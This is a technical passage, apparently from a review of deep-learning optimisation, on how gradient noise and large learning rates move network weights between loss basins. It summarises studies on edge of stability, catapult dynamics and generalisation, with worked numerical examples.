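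Wang and Wu (2023), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Noise Geometry in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, found that in two four-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10, the noise along each eigenvector was roughly proportional to the curvature along it. In ResNet-38 and VGG-13, the noise still increased with curvature, but the ratio between them varied much more.

Noise that follows the loss changes the crossing time. Along a direction of curvature a, the approximation gives an effective temperature of ηaL/B, which rises as the weights climb. Adding up ΔL/T in small slices from the floor to the top of the barrier gives a logarithm, and the exponential factor in the crossing time becomes a power:

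(L_top / L_floor)^(B/(ηa))

Huang and Deng credit Takashi Mori and colleagues with the full result, in which the logarithm of the loss governs escape and the escape rate follows a power law whose exponent depends on curvature. If η = 0.05, B = 2 and the loss at the top of the barrier is three times the loss at the valley floor, the power-law factor is 3² = 9 for a valley of curvature 20 and 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, for a valley of curvature 2. With equal noise, the same difference in curvature changed the crossing time by a factor of only 3.2.

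The formula also implies that gradient noise vanishes at a minimum with zero loss, so the weights stay there unless the minimum is unstable. In a network that can fit its data perfectly, noise can therefore drive exploration only while the loss is still well above zero.

### When noise makes a minimum unstable

Wu, Zhang and Su worked out when a zero-loss minimum becomes unstable. Close to such a minimum, the expected loss after one SGD step has a part that comes from the full-batch step, which cannot be negative, and a part that comes from the noise:

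noise part = (η²/2B)·Tr(C·H) = (μη²/B)·‖H‖²_F·L(wₜ)

If μ is at least μ₀ and the factor in front of L(wₜ) exceeds 1, the loss grows at every step on average. A minimum can therefore be stable under SGD only if

‖H‖_F ≤ √(B/μ₀)/η

The threshold 2/η for full-batch descent applies only to the largest eigenvalue, whereas the bound for SGD applies to the sum of all the eigenvalues. A minimum with many moderately steep directions can therefore exceed the SGD bound.

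Suppose a network has a million weights, and that at some minimum 100 Hessian eigenvalues equal 15 and the rest are zero. With η = 0.1, the threshold for full-batch descent is 20, so the minimum is stable, and each full-batch step cuts the loss to a quarter. With batches of 100 examples and μ = 1, the bound on ‖H‖_F is 100, but ‖H‖_F is 15 × √100 = 150. The expected loss then grows 2.5-fold at each step, because the noise contributes a factor of 2.25 and the full-batch part adds 0.25.

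This result depends on the shape of the noise. Wu, Zhang and Su also analysed noise with the same total variance spread evenly over all the weights. In the example, nearly all of this noise would fall on the flat directions, where it does not change the loss. Its contribution would be 10,000 times smaller, and the loss would still shrink to about a quarter of its value at each step. The bound for evenly spread noise loosens as the number of weights grows, whereas the bound for aligned noise does not depend on that number.

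In their experiments, the measured norm hardly depended on network size either. It stayed near 2.4 for fully connected networks of different sizes, and rose only from 7.6 to 8.6 as convolutional networks grew from 10,000 weights to a million. For VGG and ResNet classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with squared loss, the bound was close to the norm of the solutions that SGD found. The researchers also used full-batch gradient descent to reach a sharp minimum, then switched to SGD at the same learning rate. Within about ten steps, the weights reached a region of high loss.

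This exit is much faster than Kramers' formula predicts, because a noisy step that raises the loss also strengthens the noise in the next step. By contrast, Wu, Zhang and Su proved that if the noise has bounded strength and full-batch descent is stable near a minimum, the expected loss there grows at most linearly with the number of steps.

As with the threshold 2/η, instability alone does not imply exploration. The theory holds only near the minimum, where a parabola approximates the loss, so it does not predict where the weights settle next.

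Wang and Wu studied the direction in which the weights leave a minimum. Full-batch descent with too large a learning rate leaves along the steepest direction, while SGD leaves along many directions, because each of the many less steep directions receives some noise and together they outweigh the steepest one. In the example with 100 equal eigenvalues, any single direction accounts for only about 1% of the loss. They saw the same contrast in VGG-19 and ResNet-110, where 50 SGD runs that left a sharp minimum moved a long way along flatter directions, while full-batch descent kept mostly to the sharp ones.

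They suggest that this helps SGD find flat places, and illustrate it with the loss

L(w₁, w₂) = w₂² / [2(w₁² + 1)]

The valley floor is the line w₂ = 0, and it gets flatter as w₁ moves away from zero. When Wang and Wu cycled the learning rate, SGD travelled along the floor to flatter stretches, while full-batch descent only bounced between the walls at every learning rate they tried. By the strict definition, however, SGD did not explore either, because the whole floor belongs to one basin.

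### Experiments that replace the noise

Researchers can test how the shape of the noise matters by adding noise of their own design to full-batch gradient descent. *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2020) reports that Zhanxing Zhu and colleagues compared two kinds of noise of equal strength in 2018. Descent left sharp minima more easily with noise that carried information about curvature than with noise spread evenly over all directions, and full-batch descent with evenly spread noise generalised worse than SGD.

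Wu, Hu and colleagues then asked whether the type of random distribution also matters. They gave each training example a random weight at every step:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η Σᵢ Wᵢ ∇ℓᵢ(wₜ)

SGD is the special case in which Wᵢ is 1/B for the examples in the batch and 0 for the others. Any other random weights with the same mean and covariance produce noise of the same strength and shape but a different type. The researchers tried Gaussian weights, independent on-or-off weights and a mixture that was neither Gaussian nor like SGD's.

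They trained a small convolutional network on 1,000 images of clothing, a VGG-11 on 25,000 house numbers and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. All the versions reached about the same test accuracy as SGD, and the version with Gaussian weights converged faster. Drawing the randomness independently for each example was therefore enough to match SGD's accuracy. In Zhu's experiments, drawing it independently for each network weight was not enough, even with the right variance for each one, because this destroys the link between the noise and the curvature.

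Researchers disagree about whether gradient noise has heavy tails, meaning that very large kicks are much more common than in a Gaussian distribution. Huang and Deng, who describe the evidence as contested, explain that if the tails are heavy, a rare kick could throw the weights out of a valley in one jump. The time to leave would then depend mainly on the valley's width, not the height of the barrier. For language models, some researchers trace the heavy tails to the very uneven frequencies of words in text. Experiments by Wu, Hu and colleagues suggest that heavy tails matter little for test accuracy in image classifiers, although they did not measure escapes from valleys.

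The same method can restore noise to large-batch training. Large batches have weaker noise and gave lower test accuracy in these experiments. Wu, Hu and colleagues randomly weighted the examples within each large batch and tuned the strength of the added noise for the best result. On CIFAR-10, with data augmentation and other standard techniques, a ResNet-18 trained this way did as well as one trained with small batches. In two simpler set-ups without those techniques, the method did better than small-batch training. Mori and Ueda (2020), in *Improved generalization by noise enhancement*, also improved large-batch training by amplifying its noise without changing the learning rate.

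Noise of the right strength and shape thus improves test accuracy, but not necessarily by moving the weights between basins. Wu, Hu and colleagues themselves doubt that explanation. If SGD regularly escaped minima, the training loss should jump visibly late in training, and in ordinary training it does not.

### Where the comparison with Brownian motion fails

Most theories of escape model SGD's separate steps as continuous random motion, like the Brownian motion of a particle in a fluid. Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* that this is wrong at the learning rates people use. They describe SGD as deterministic descent on a landscape that changes with every batch.

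The error appears when one follows the probability distribution of the weights over one step and expands it in powers of η. In one dimension, the exact expansion has a spreading term proportional to

η²[D(w) + (∇L(w))²]

where D is the variance of the batch gradient. The usual continuous equation keeps η²D and drops η²(∇L)², which is of the same order.

The omission can make the continuous equation predict that a minimum is stable when it is unstable under SGD. Suppose the curvature along some direction averages λ but varies from batch to batch with variance Γ. In the continuous equation, the variance of the weights stays bounded if ηΓ < 2λ. Under SGD, it stays bounded only if ηΓ < λ(2 − ηλ). With η = 0.1, λ = 10 and Γ = 150, ηΓ is 15, which is below the continuous equation's limit of 20 but above SGD's limit of 10. The variance of the weights therefore grows by half at every step, and SGD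 quickly leaves the minimum.

Ignashin and colleagues also predict how far the weights spread near a minimum. Along steep directions, the variance levels off at a value proportional to η and roughly independent of curvature. Along nearly flat directions, it keeps growing with the number of steps. They tested the first prediction on a language model with 6.6 million weights, starting 50 SGD runs from one point and tracking them along the 20 steepest directions at three learning rates. The discrete-time formula matched the measured variance, while the continuous-time formula gave values that were too low, by a margin that grew with the learning rate. In a smaller model, whose full Hessian they could compute, they observed both the levelling off and the continued growth.

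The correction matters less at small learning rates, and adding the missing term to the continuous equation fixes its prediction in the one-dimensional example. Like the stability bound, the analysis covers only the region near a minimum. Unlimited spreading along flat directions is drift along a valley floor, so it does not show that SGD crosses barriers.

### Branching from a noisy run

Yang and colleagues ran the branching test on a fully connected network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using SGD with a batch size of 50 and a learning rate of 0.05. They repeated the experiment 20 times. They measured flatness as the inverse of the geometric mean of the ten largest Hessian eigenvalues.

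Copies that branched off later settled in flatter regions with lower test loss. The improvement was rapid at first and slowed around the freezing time, after which all the endpoints were similar. In most settings, freezing happened by the step at which the network first classified every training image correctly. This fits the split-training experiments of Frankle and colleagues, in which batch noise affected the outcome only early in training.

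Yang and colleagues then varied the noise by training with learning rates from 0.002 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 10 to 500, making 20 runs from the same starting weights at each combination. Freezing time, measured as steps multiplied by the learning rate, rose with η/B, the ratio of learning rate to batch size. Runs with stronger noise also ended farther apart and in flatter regions of the loss landscape. Later freezing by this measure need not make training slower, since small batches give more updates per epoch and high learning rates make each update larger.

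Test accuracy hardly varied in this task. The best of the 20 runs improved with stronger noise, but the best of any group tends to improve when its members differ more, even if the average stays the same. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that noise selects flatter endpoints than that it selects endpoints that generalise better.

The gains in flatness and test loss may also have other causes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the increase in flatness during full-batch descent comes from the rescaling of ReLU layers, but argue that this affects all copies alike. They also attribute a late rise in test loss to the network's outputs growing more extreme, not to more mistakes, so differences in test loss between endpoints may partly reflect confidence. Even a difference in the number of mistakes would not prove that two endpoints lie in different basins. Separate SGD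 runs from the same start ended in clusters separated by loss barriers, so there are probably several basins, but the steady improvement along one run could come from both drift within a basin and jumps between basins.

### A model of hopping and freezing

To explain these results, Yang and colleagues built a landscape with two coordinates. Training moves the weights along y, and the valley they are in splits into a flat branch on one side of x = 0 and a sharp branch on the other:

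L(x, y) = L₀(y) + x(x − g₁(y))/f₁(y) for x ≥ 0

L(x, y) = L₀(y) + x(x + g₂(y))/f₂(y) for x < 0

The functions g₁ and g₂ set the positions of the two valley floors, and f₁ and f₂ set how flat the valleys are, since the curvature across a valley is 2/f. The flat valley is always γ = f₁/f₂ times as flat as the sharp one. Both floors are equally deep, so any preference for one valley must come from flatness. As y increases, both valleys flatten and the barrier between them rises.

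The noise has covariance 2σH, where σ stands for its strength and falls as the batch grows. This gives each valley its own temperature, 2ησ/f. If γ = 10 and the barrier is three times the temperature of the sharp valley, it is 30 times the temperature of the flat one. The weights leave the sharp valley easily and almost never leave the flat one. The odds of finding them in the flat valley are, in the approximation of Yang and colleagues,

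√γ · exp[ΔL(f₁ − f₂)/(2ησ)]

In this example the exponential is e²⁷, or about 500 billion, whereas equal noise would favour the flat valley by only about 3 to 1. The factor √γ is less certain, because the method that produces it counts arrivals at the ridge between the valleys without allowing for weights that fall back to the side they came from. For equal noise, this method gives odds of γ to 1, whereas the Gibbs distribution gives √γ to 1. This omission does not affect the exponential.

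The formula seems to contradict the experiment. At any fixed y, stronger noise makes the exponent smaller and so weakens the preference for the flat valley. However, the weights do not stay at a fixed y. They move along it while the barrier rises, and the odds stop changing once crossings become too rare to keep up. Stronger noise postpones that moment to a larger y, where the valleys differ more. Putting the two effects together, Yang and colleagues find that the final odds grow as

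(ησ)^((γ−1)/2)

so doubling the noise doubles the odds when γ = 3 and raises them by about 40% when γ = 2. In simulations with 2,000 runs at each setting, half starting on each side, the share ending in the flat valley rose with both η and σ.

This mechanism differs from the stability bound because both valleys are stable throughout, and the noise only makes one of them harder to leave. However, it depends on the model's assumptions that the valleys split early and flatten together, and that the barrier between them rises. If the flat valley in a real landscape appeared only after the barriers had risen, stronger early noise would not help to find it.

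### When the bad minimum is the flat one

*A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Lan, Schäfer and Liu, 2025) uses a toy landscape to separate flatness from generalisation. Thirty functions of two variables represent the data distribution. All 30 have a minimum at (7, 7), and each also has a pit or a bump at one of eight other points. A training set consists of 30 draws with replacement from these functions, and the training loss is the average of the drawn functions.

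Several pits can fall in the same place by chance. In one training set, they formed a minimum at (7, 1) that was both deeper and broader than the one at (7, 7). Because the minimum at (7, 1) resulted from which functions happened to be sampled, a solution there performed poorly on the full set of functions.

The researchers compared SGD, full-batch descent, and full-batch descent with added data-independent Gaussian noise, running each from 100 starting points. SGD's test loss averaged 5.33, while the other two methods averaged between 11 and 14. On the training set with the misleading pit, SGD settled at (7, 7) even though the rival minimum was better by every measure the training loss provides.

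This happens because the gradients differ more between examples near (7, 1) than near (7, 7). Near (7, 7), every function slopes towards the same point, so the choice of batch makes little difference. Near (7, 1), some functions have a pit and others don't, so the gradient changes a lot from batch to batch and keeps pushing the weights away. Generic noise is equally strong in both places.

Lan and colleagues connect this to the bootstrap, a statistical method that estimates how much a result would change with new data by resampling the data at hand. Each batch is such a resample. Under assumptions that include small learning rates and a solution that barely moves when one example changes, they show that the expected gap between training and test loss is approximately

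½·Tr(H·V)

where V measures how far the final weights move when one training example is replaced. The gradient noise accumulated over training estimates one part of an upper bound on this quantity, and SGD tends to avoid places where the noise is large.

SGD does not control the other part of the bound, and from some starting points in the toy problem it still reached a poor solution. In one such case, adding a penalty for that part led to a good solution. The penalty also lowered the average test loss of a small convolutional network on images of clothing, but training took 2.2 times as long, and with a high learning rate the penalty could make the result worse.

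In the squared-loss approximation, gradients vary a lot in steep directions, so avoiding noise is the same as avoiding sharpness. The toy problem separates the two, and SGD's behaviour depended on the noise rather than the sharpness. This supports premise 3 of the argument for exploration without relying on flatness, although only in two dimensions and on a landscape designed so that the good minimum is the one that all the examples share.

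### Strength, shape and timing

"More noise" can refer to several quantities that do not change together. Even the strength of the noise is measured by η/B in the escape formulas, while the stability bound depends on η/√B. The table shows how common changes to the settings affect each of these quantities and the stability threshold of full-batch descent.

| Change | η/B | η/√B | Threshold 2/η |
|---|---|---|---|
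| Halve the batch size | Doubles | Rises by 41% | Unchanged |
| Double the learning rate | Doubles | Doubles | Halves |
| Double both | Unchanged | Rises by 41% | Halves |
| Double the learning rate, quadruple the batch size | Halves | Unchanged | Halves |

A result obtained by halving the batch size therefore does not carry over automatically to doubling the learning rate, even though both double η/B.

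How gradient noise is distributed can matter more than its overall strength. In the example with a million weights, spreading the same variance evenly reduced its effect on stability 10,000-fold. In the toy landscape of Lan and colleagues, the noise mattered because it was stronger at the bad minimum than at the good one. An engineer who compensates for a large batch by adding the same amount of noise to every weight would restore the noise's overall strength but not its distribution.

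In the two-valley model, noise can affect which valley the weights settle in only until freezing, after which it just moves them around inside that valley. Yang and colleagues could not separate the effects of timing and strength in their grid, because they held η and B constant within each run and stronger noise always came with a longer period of hopping. Switching between small and large batches at different points in a run, with the learning rate fixed, would separate them. If noise works by exploration, small batches should help mainly before the freezing time, and any benefit from using them only afterwards would have to come from movement within one basin.

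## Exploration driven by large steps

Long steps can move the weights to another basin even without gradient noise.

### A worked example

Take one weight x and the loss

f(x) = min(x², 10(x − 1)²)

This loss has a broad valley around x = 0, with curvature 2, and a narrow one around x = 1, with curvature 20. The loss is zero at both minima and rises to about 0.58 between them. The narrow valley runs from about 0.76 to 1.46. Gradient descent with learning rate η is stable only where the curvature is below 2/η, so it can settle in the narrow valley only if η is below 0.1, and in the broad one only if η is below 1.

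Suppose x starts at 1.01, almost at the floor of the narrow valley. With η = 0.03, each step multiplies x − 1 by 1 − 0.03 × 20 = 0.4, so x goes to 1.004, then 1.0016, and settles at 1. With η = 0.3, each step multiplies x − 1 by 1 − 0.3 × 20 = −5.

| Step | x | Loss | Valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 0.001 | Narrow |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.025 | Narrow |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.625 | Narrow |
| 3 | −0.25 | 0.0625 | Broad |
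| 4 | −0.10 | 0.010 | Broad |
| 5 | −0.04 | 0.0016 | Broad |

At step 3 the weight lands in the broad valley, where each step multiplies x by 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4, so it converges to 0. This is exploration in the strict sense, because small-step descent leads to 1 from x = 1.25 but to 0 from x = −0.25.

The escape depends much less on the height of the hill than an escape by noise, whose waiting time grows exponentially with that height. In this example, a run that starts a millionth of a unit from x = 1 leaves the narrow valley in nine steps. If the valley were ten times as wide with the same curvature, it would be a hundred times as deep, but the escape would take only one or two more steps.

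Depth does not affect the choice of valley either. If the floor of the narrow valley were 0.1 lower, it would be the better minimum, but the gradients along the path would be the same and descent would leave the valley at the same step. Large steps therefore select only for low curvature, so they improve generalisation only where minima with low curvature generalise better.

A long step does not always take the weight out of the narrow valley for good. With η = 0.3, a weight that starts at exactly x = 0.8 moves to x = 2, then back to 0.8, and alternates between the two points forever. Runs that start close to 0.8 move away from this cycle and end at 0, but they may re-enter the narrow valley on the way.

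### The catapult

Unlike the two fixed curvatures in the example, the curvature of a neural network's loss changes as the weights move, and an overly large learning rate can push the weights to a place where the curvature is low enough for training to converge. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020) called this the catapult effect in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* and worked it out exactly for a small model.

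The model has one hidden layer of n units, no nonlinearity, and a single training example with input 1 and label 0. Its output is f = u·v/√n, where u and v are the two layers' weight vectors, and its loss is f²/2. Its curvature is λ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/n. One step of gradient descent subtracts ηfv/√n from u and ηfu/√n from v. Substituting these into the definitions of f and λ gives, with nothing neglected,

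fₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλₜ + η²fₜ²/n) fₜ

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + (ηfₜ²/n)(ηλₜ − 4)

For a wide network the terms with n in the denominator are tiny at first, so the output is multiplied by about 1 − ηλ at each step while the curvature barely changes. What happens next depends on the product of the learning rate and the initial curvature λ₀:

- If ηλ₀ is below 2, the output shrinks to zero before the curvature has changed noticeably. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the lazy phase.
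- If ηλ₀ is between 2 and 4, the output grows until fₜ² is comparable to n. The curvature then falls quickly, because ηλ − 4 is negative. Once ηλ is below 2 the output shrinks again and training converges. This is the catapult phase.
- If ηλ₀ is above 4, the growing output raises the curvature, which makes the output grow faster still, and training diverges.

With n = 1,000, λ₀ = 2, η = 1.5 and an initial output of 1, the equations give the following run.

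| Step | Output f | ηλ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 3.00 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.99 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 14.1 | 2.81 | 99 |
| 5 | −19.2 | 2.28 | 185 |
| 6 | 8.6 | 0.85 | 37 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 0.26 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.009 |

The loss rises 370-fold and then falls almost to zero, and the curvature ends at about a sixteenth of its initial value. The loss grows for a number of steps proportional to log n, so in practical networks this phase ends within about the first hundred steps.

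The catapult in this model moves the weights to a flatter part of the same basin, so it is not exploration by the strict definition. Every zero-loss solution has u·v = 0. Shrinking both vectors to zero and then growing them into any other solution keeps u·v at zero throughout, so all the solutions form one connected set with one basin.

Lewkowycz and colleagues tested the same ranges on real networks trained with squared loss. They measured curvature by the largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel, a matrix built from the gradients of the network's outputs. In wide networks, this eigenvalue behaves much like the largest Hessian eigenvalue. The transition at ηλ₀ = 2 matched the model in a fully connected network on MNIST and in a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. The loss spike lasted fewer than ten steps. For networks with ReLU units, the upper limit was ηλ₀ of about 12, higher than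 in the model.

Whether the catapult improves test accuracy depends on how one compares the runs. With a fixed number of steps, the best accuracy always came from learning rates above 2/λ₀, but smaller rates may not have moved the weights far enough in that many steps. Lewkowycz and colleagues therefore also held the product of learning rate and number of steps constant, and finished every run at the same low rate to equalise the final noise. The wide residual network still did best above 2/λ₀, but a plain convolutional network reached the same accuracy at all rates up to the maximum, and its accuracy did not correlate with curvature.

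Gradient descent can lose its preference for flatter solutions when the step size is near the top of the stable range. Liang and Montufar (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, analysed matrix factorisation, a family of problems that includes models like the one above. They found that near-critical step sizes make descent chaotic. Where a run ends depends so sensitively on its starting weights that no simple bias towards flat solutions or small weights remains. With regularisation, the boundary between starting weights that lead to convergence and those that lead to divergence is a fractal.

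### The edge of stability

Classical theory guarantees that gradient descent converges if the step size η is below 2/L, where L is the largest curvature anywhere on the landscape. In *Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent*, Ahn et al. (2022) note that practical training often breaks this condition and still converges, though unstably. Cohen and colleagues had already found that in full-batch descent, the sharpness rises until it reaches 2/η and then stays close to that value, while the loss fluctuates from step to step but falls over longer periods. They named this state the edge of stability.

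A valley whose walls vary in steepness along its length shows why sharpness stops rising. Let the loss be L(x, y) = ½yx² for positive y, so that the curvature across the valley is y, and let η = 0.1, so that the threshold is 20. Gradient descent starts at y = 21 and x = 0.1. The first steps each multiply x by about −1.1, so x bounces between the walls in growing swings. Each step also lowers y by 0.05x², because the loss on the walls is lower where they are less steep. This decrease is tiny while x is small, but by the time x has grown to about 1.5, y has fallen to 20. After that, x shrinks to zero while y continues down to just under 19. The bouncing has moved the weights to a part of the valley where gradient descent is stable at this learning rate.

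In this toy valley, as in the catapult model when ηλ < 4, nothing pushes the sharpness back up, so the correction happens once. In the networks Cohen and colleagues trained, the sharpness tends to rise whenever it is below the threshold, so small corrections recur for the rest of the run.

Most of this movement is oscillation, not exploration. Cohen and colleagues found that the weights move back and forth along the steepest directions around a centre that stays fixed in those directions. The full-batch VGG-11 runs of Xing and colleagues are consistent with this.

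Batch noise lowers the sharpness further. Under SGD, the sharpness of the full-data loss levels off below 2/η. In *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024), Andreyev and Beneventano found that a different quantity, which they call batch sharpness, settles at 2/η instead. Batch sharpness is the curvature of a batch's own loss in the direction of that batch's gradient, averaged over batches. They prove that SGD can be unstable even when the full-data sharpness is below 2/η, if batch sharpness is above it.

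SGD can become unstable at a smaller step size than full-batch gradient descent, even with only two training examples. Suppose their losses are 10x² and 10y². Each has curvature 20 along its own gradient, so batch sharpness at a batch size of 1 is 20. The average loss is 5x² + 5y², which has curvature 10 in both directions. Full-batch descent is therefore stable up to a step size of η = 0.2, while SGD with single examples is stable only up to η = 0.1, because a larger step on either example overshoots far enough to increase that example's loss.

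Andreyev and Beneventano left open what keeps the full-data sharpness low during training, and *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) proposes a mechanism. Part of the reason may be that noise makes the parameters drift along a valley floor towards less steep walls. This drift continues below the threshold and doesn't require moving to another basin.

### Separating step size from noise

A higher learning rate both lengthens the steps and strengthens the gradient noise. In *Special Properties of Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates*, Mohtashami, Jaggi and Stich (2023) try to separate these two effects, using theorems and an experiment on a network.

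Their main theorem concerns full-batch descent on a landscape with a good minimum x⋆ and a bad one x†. Inside a region M around the bad minimum, the slope must satisfy

∇f(x)·(x − x†) ≥ μ†‖x − x†‖²

so the loss rises steeply away from x†. Everywhere else the curvature is at most L, and the same inequality holds with x⋆ in place of x† and a constant μ⋆ in place of μ†. If μ† is larger than 2L²/μ⋆, there are learning rates that satisfy

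2/μ† < η ≤ μ⋆/L²

Descent from a random starting point converges to the good minimum with probability 1 at any such rate, but a run that starts inside M converges to the bad one if the rate is small enough.

The proof follows the worked example. Inside M, the gradient is at least μ† times the distance to x†, so each step is more than twice that distance long and lands farther away on the other side. Outside M, each step brings the weights closer to x⋆. In the example, μ† is 20 and both L and μ⋆ are 2, so the range of learning rates is 0.1 to 0.5. The theorem also requires the two minima to be far apart compared with the width of M, so that the weights cannot return to M. At η = 0.3, the minima in the example would need to be about nine units apart, but they are one unit apart. The condition excludes returns such as the endless cycle between 0.8 and 2.

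Large steps can also pass over a bad region entirely. Mohtashami and colleagues prove an upper bound on the chance of ever landing in such a region from a random start, and the bound tightens as the learning rate rises. It is of little use when there are many weights. Suppose that ημ⋆ is one half and that runs start up to twice as far from the good minimum as the region's nearest edge. The bound is then 4ᵈ times the region's share of the starting volume, where d is the number of weights. With one weight and a 1% share, the bound is 4%. With ten weights, the factor 4ᵈ is about a million.

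Another of their results compares large steps with strong noise. They construct a one-dimensional loss with a broad valley around the good minimum (curvature 2, about 2.9 units to the nearest edge) and a very steep valley around the bad one (curvature 900, 0.4 units on each side), and add random noise between −σ and σ to every gradient. At a small learning rate η, no value of σ both guarantees that the weight escapes the steep valley and lets it stay in the broad one. The weight may stay in the steep valley as long as σ² is at most 144/η, but once σ² exceeds about 67/η, the noise is certain to push it out of the broad valley eventually. With η between 0.4 and 0.5 and σ between 5.1 and 5.5, the weight leaves the steep valley because its steps overshoot, and the noise is too weak to push it out of the broad one.

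This argument relies on noise that is equally strong everywhere. Mohtashami and colleagues acknowledge that batch noise is not, but expect their conclusion to hold for it too. It may not, because in the two-valley model of Yang and colleagues, noise that is stronger in the sharp valley drives the optimiser out of that valley but not out of the flat one.

The experiment on a network uses a ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, trained on CIFAR-10 with momentum. To raise the noise without raising the learning rate, Mohtashami and colleagues use each batch for k steps in a row before drawing the next. If the gradient changes little over those k steps, the batch's random error adds up k times in the same direction. Ten repeated steps at a tenth of the rate then carry the same noise as one step at the full rate, whereas ten small steps on ten different batches have only a tenth of the variance.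 They compared three recipes, and gave the last the same starting weights and the same order of batches as the first:

1. a learning rate of 0.01 for 200 epochs;
2. a learning rate of 0.001 for 2,000 epochs;
3. a learning rate of 0.001 for 200 passes over the data with ten repeats of each batch, followed by ten epochs without repeats.

Averaged over three runs, the large rate gave the best test accuracy and the small rate without repeats gave the worst. Repeats narrowed the gap but did not close it. Mohtashami and colleagues report the accuracies only as curves. Ending the repeats earlier in training made no significant difference, and results on CIFAR-100 were similar. Without momentum and weight decay, and with rates of 0.05 and 0.005, repeats brought no improvement, while the gap between the large and the small rate remained.

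The control shows that, in this network, a large learning rate has a benefit beyond that of noise with the same nominal variance. But it does not hold the noise fully constant, because it assumes that the gradient changes little, which is false in steep directions. Suppose the loss on one batch has its minimum at a distance b from the minimum of the average loss, along a direction of curvature a. This offset moves the weight by ηab in one step at rate η. Ten steps at η/10 move it by [1 − (1 − ηa/10)¹⁰]b, since the weight stops when it reaches the batch's own minimum. For ηa = 0.1, the two displacements are nearly equal, at 0.1b and 0.096b. For ηa = 3, they are 3b and 0.97b, so the ten small steps produce only about a third of the displacement. The control is therefore weakest in steep directions, where noise affects stability most.

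The accuracies also do not show whether any run changed basin. To test this, Mohtashami and colleagues first trained the network for 20 epochs with repeats at a learning rate of 0.001, to get close to a minimum that a small rate would find. They then switched to full-batch descent, which has no batch noise, at either 0.001 or 0.01. At 0.01 the training loss rose sharply and fell again, and the weights moved in a different direction. When they lowered the rate back to 0.001 after 400 steps, the weights stayed on the new path.

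This is close to a branching test, and it shows that the step size alone can redirect a run, but it is weaker evidence that the run changed basin. The loss rose along the straight line from the starting point to weights from the first few steps, as it would on the wall of a valley, but fell along the line to weights from later in the run. No barrier separated the start from those later weights, so the spike may have been a short climb up a wall within one region of the landscape. Mohtashami and colleagues conjecture that such escapes happen throughout training, but they saw no similar spikes later on. They also leave open whether the minima that large steps avoid generalise worse.

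### When the rate is too high

If moving between basins were always useful, the best initial learning rate would be the highest one from which training could still recover. Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?* by training networks at different constant rates, then examining how each rate affected later training.

A constant learning rate is hard to define in modern networks because their normalisation layers rescale their inputs. Multiplying the weights before such a layer by a constant leaves the output unchanged, so a step of a given length changes the function less when the weights are large. Sadrtdinov and colleagues removed this effect by keeping the weights of a ResNet-18 on a sphere of fixed radius. They trained it on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs at a single learning rate, then either trained it for another 200 epochs at one of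 several small rates or averaged its weights over further epochs at the original rate. Below a certain rate, which they call the convergence threshold, the first 200 epochs end in a minimum. Above it, the loss settles at a noisy level, which they call chaotic equilibrium, and at the highest rates the network does no better than random guessing.

| Rate in the first phase | First phase | After lowering the rate | Solutions reached from one checkpoint |
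|---|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | Converges | Hardly changes | In the same minimum |
| Just above the threshold | Noisy loss that stops falling | Best accuracy, whichever small rate follows | Close together, with no barrier between them |
| Well above the threshold | Noisy loss, stuck at a higher level | Worse, and dependent on the small rate | Far apart, with barriers in training error |
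| Highest | Random guessing | Better than a fresh start at the lowest rates | About as far apart as unrelated networks |

Training at learning rates in a narrow band just above the threshold produced networks that no constant lower rate could match. Sadrtdinov and colleagues also trained at constant rates near the threshold until the loss converged, for up to 20,000 epochs. These runs reached about the same accuracy as a drop from the corresponding rate, but training time rose so steeply with the rate that achieving the best result was impractical.

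When the initial learning rate is within the band, the network seems to find a good region of the landscape before the rate drops, because every small rate then leads to nearly the same place. When the initial rate is well above the band, a single checkpoint leads to different basins depending on the small rate, so the first phase has not settled on one. Sadrtdinov and colleagues describe these runs as covering a vast area of the landscape with varied minima, and this wider movement went with worse results.

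Lowering the learning rate more slowly recovers most of the performance lost by starting too high. When they took a network from well above the threshold, trained it for 200 epochs at a rate inside the good band and only then lowered the rate further, it performed almost as well as networks that had started in the band. Its time above the threshold used extra computation and brought no benefit. The usual practice of starting high and lowering the rate gradually therefore works even when the initial rate is too high, because the schedule passes through the good band on the way down. Iyer and colleagues did not test this, because they varied only the time spent at the high rate.

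This is the clearest evidence that more exploration is not always better, but it has two gaps. Distances between solutions that start from one checkpoint measure movement only indirectly, and nobody branched off copies of the network at several points in the first phase to count how often training changed basin. The batch size was also fixed, so higher learning rates brought stronger noise as well as longer steps, and the results do not show which one did the harm.

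Raising the learning rate after convergence gave more direct evidence that the weights had changed basin. When a network converged at a rate far below the threshold and then trained at a much higher rate that still allowed convergence, its weights left their minimum and settled some distance away, across an error barrier, with better test accuracy. The network's final performance was no better than that of one trained at the higher rate from the start, so the initial basin did not permanently limit it.

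Flatness did not explain which networks generalised best. Sadrtdinov and colleagues compared test error with sharpness, measured by the average size of the batch gradients, at a fixed training loss. Among solutions fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, flatter ones had lower test error. Across checkpoints trained with different initial learning rates, this relation disappeared or reversed, and two groups with similar test error differed in sharpness by almost a factor of two.

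The networks from the good band did differ in what they had learned. In an artificial task with 16 features, any one of which was enough to classify the data, these networks relied heavily on a few features, while networks trained at low rates used all of them weakly. On photographs, the networks from the good band relied most on detail of medium fineness. Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2023), in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, likewise trace a bias towards simple predictors to large steps that bounce between the walls of a valley. This bouncing does not require a change of basin.

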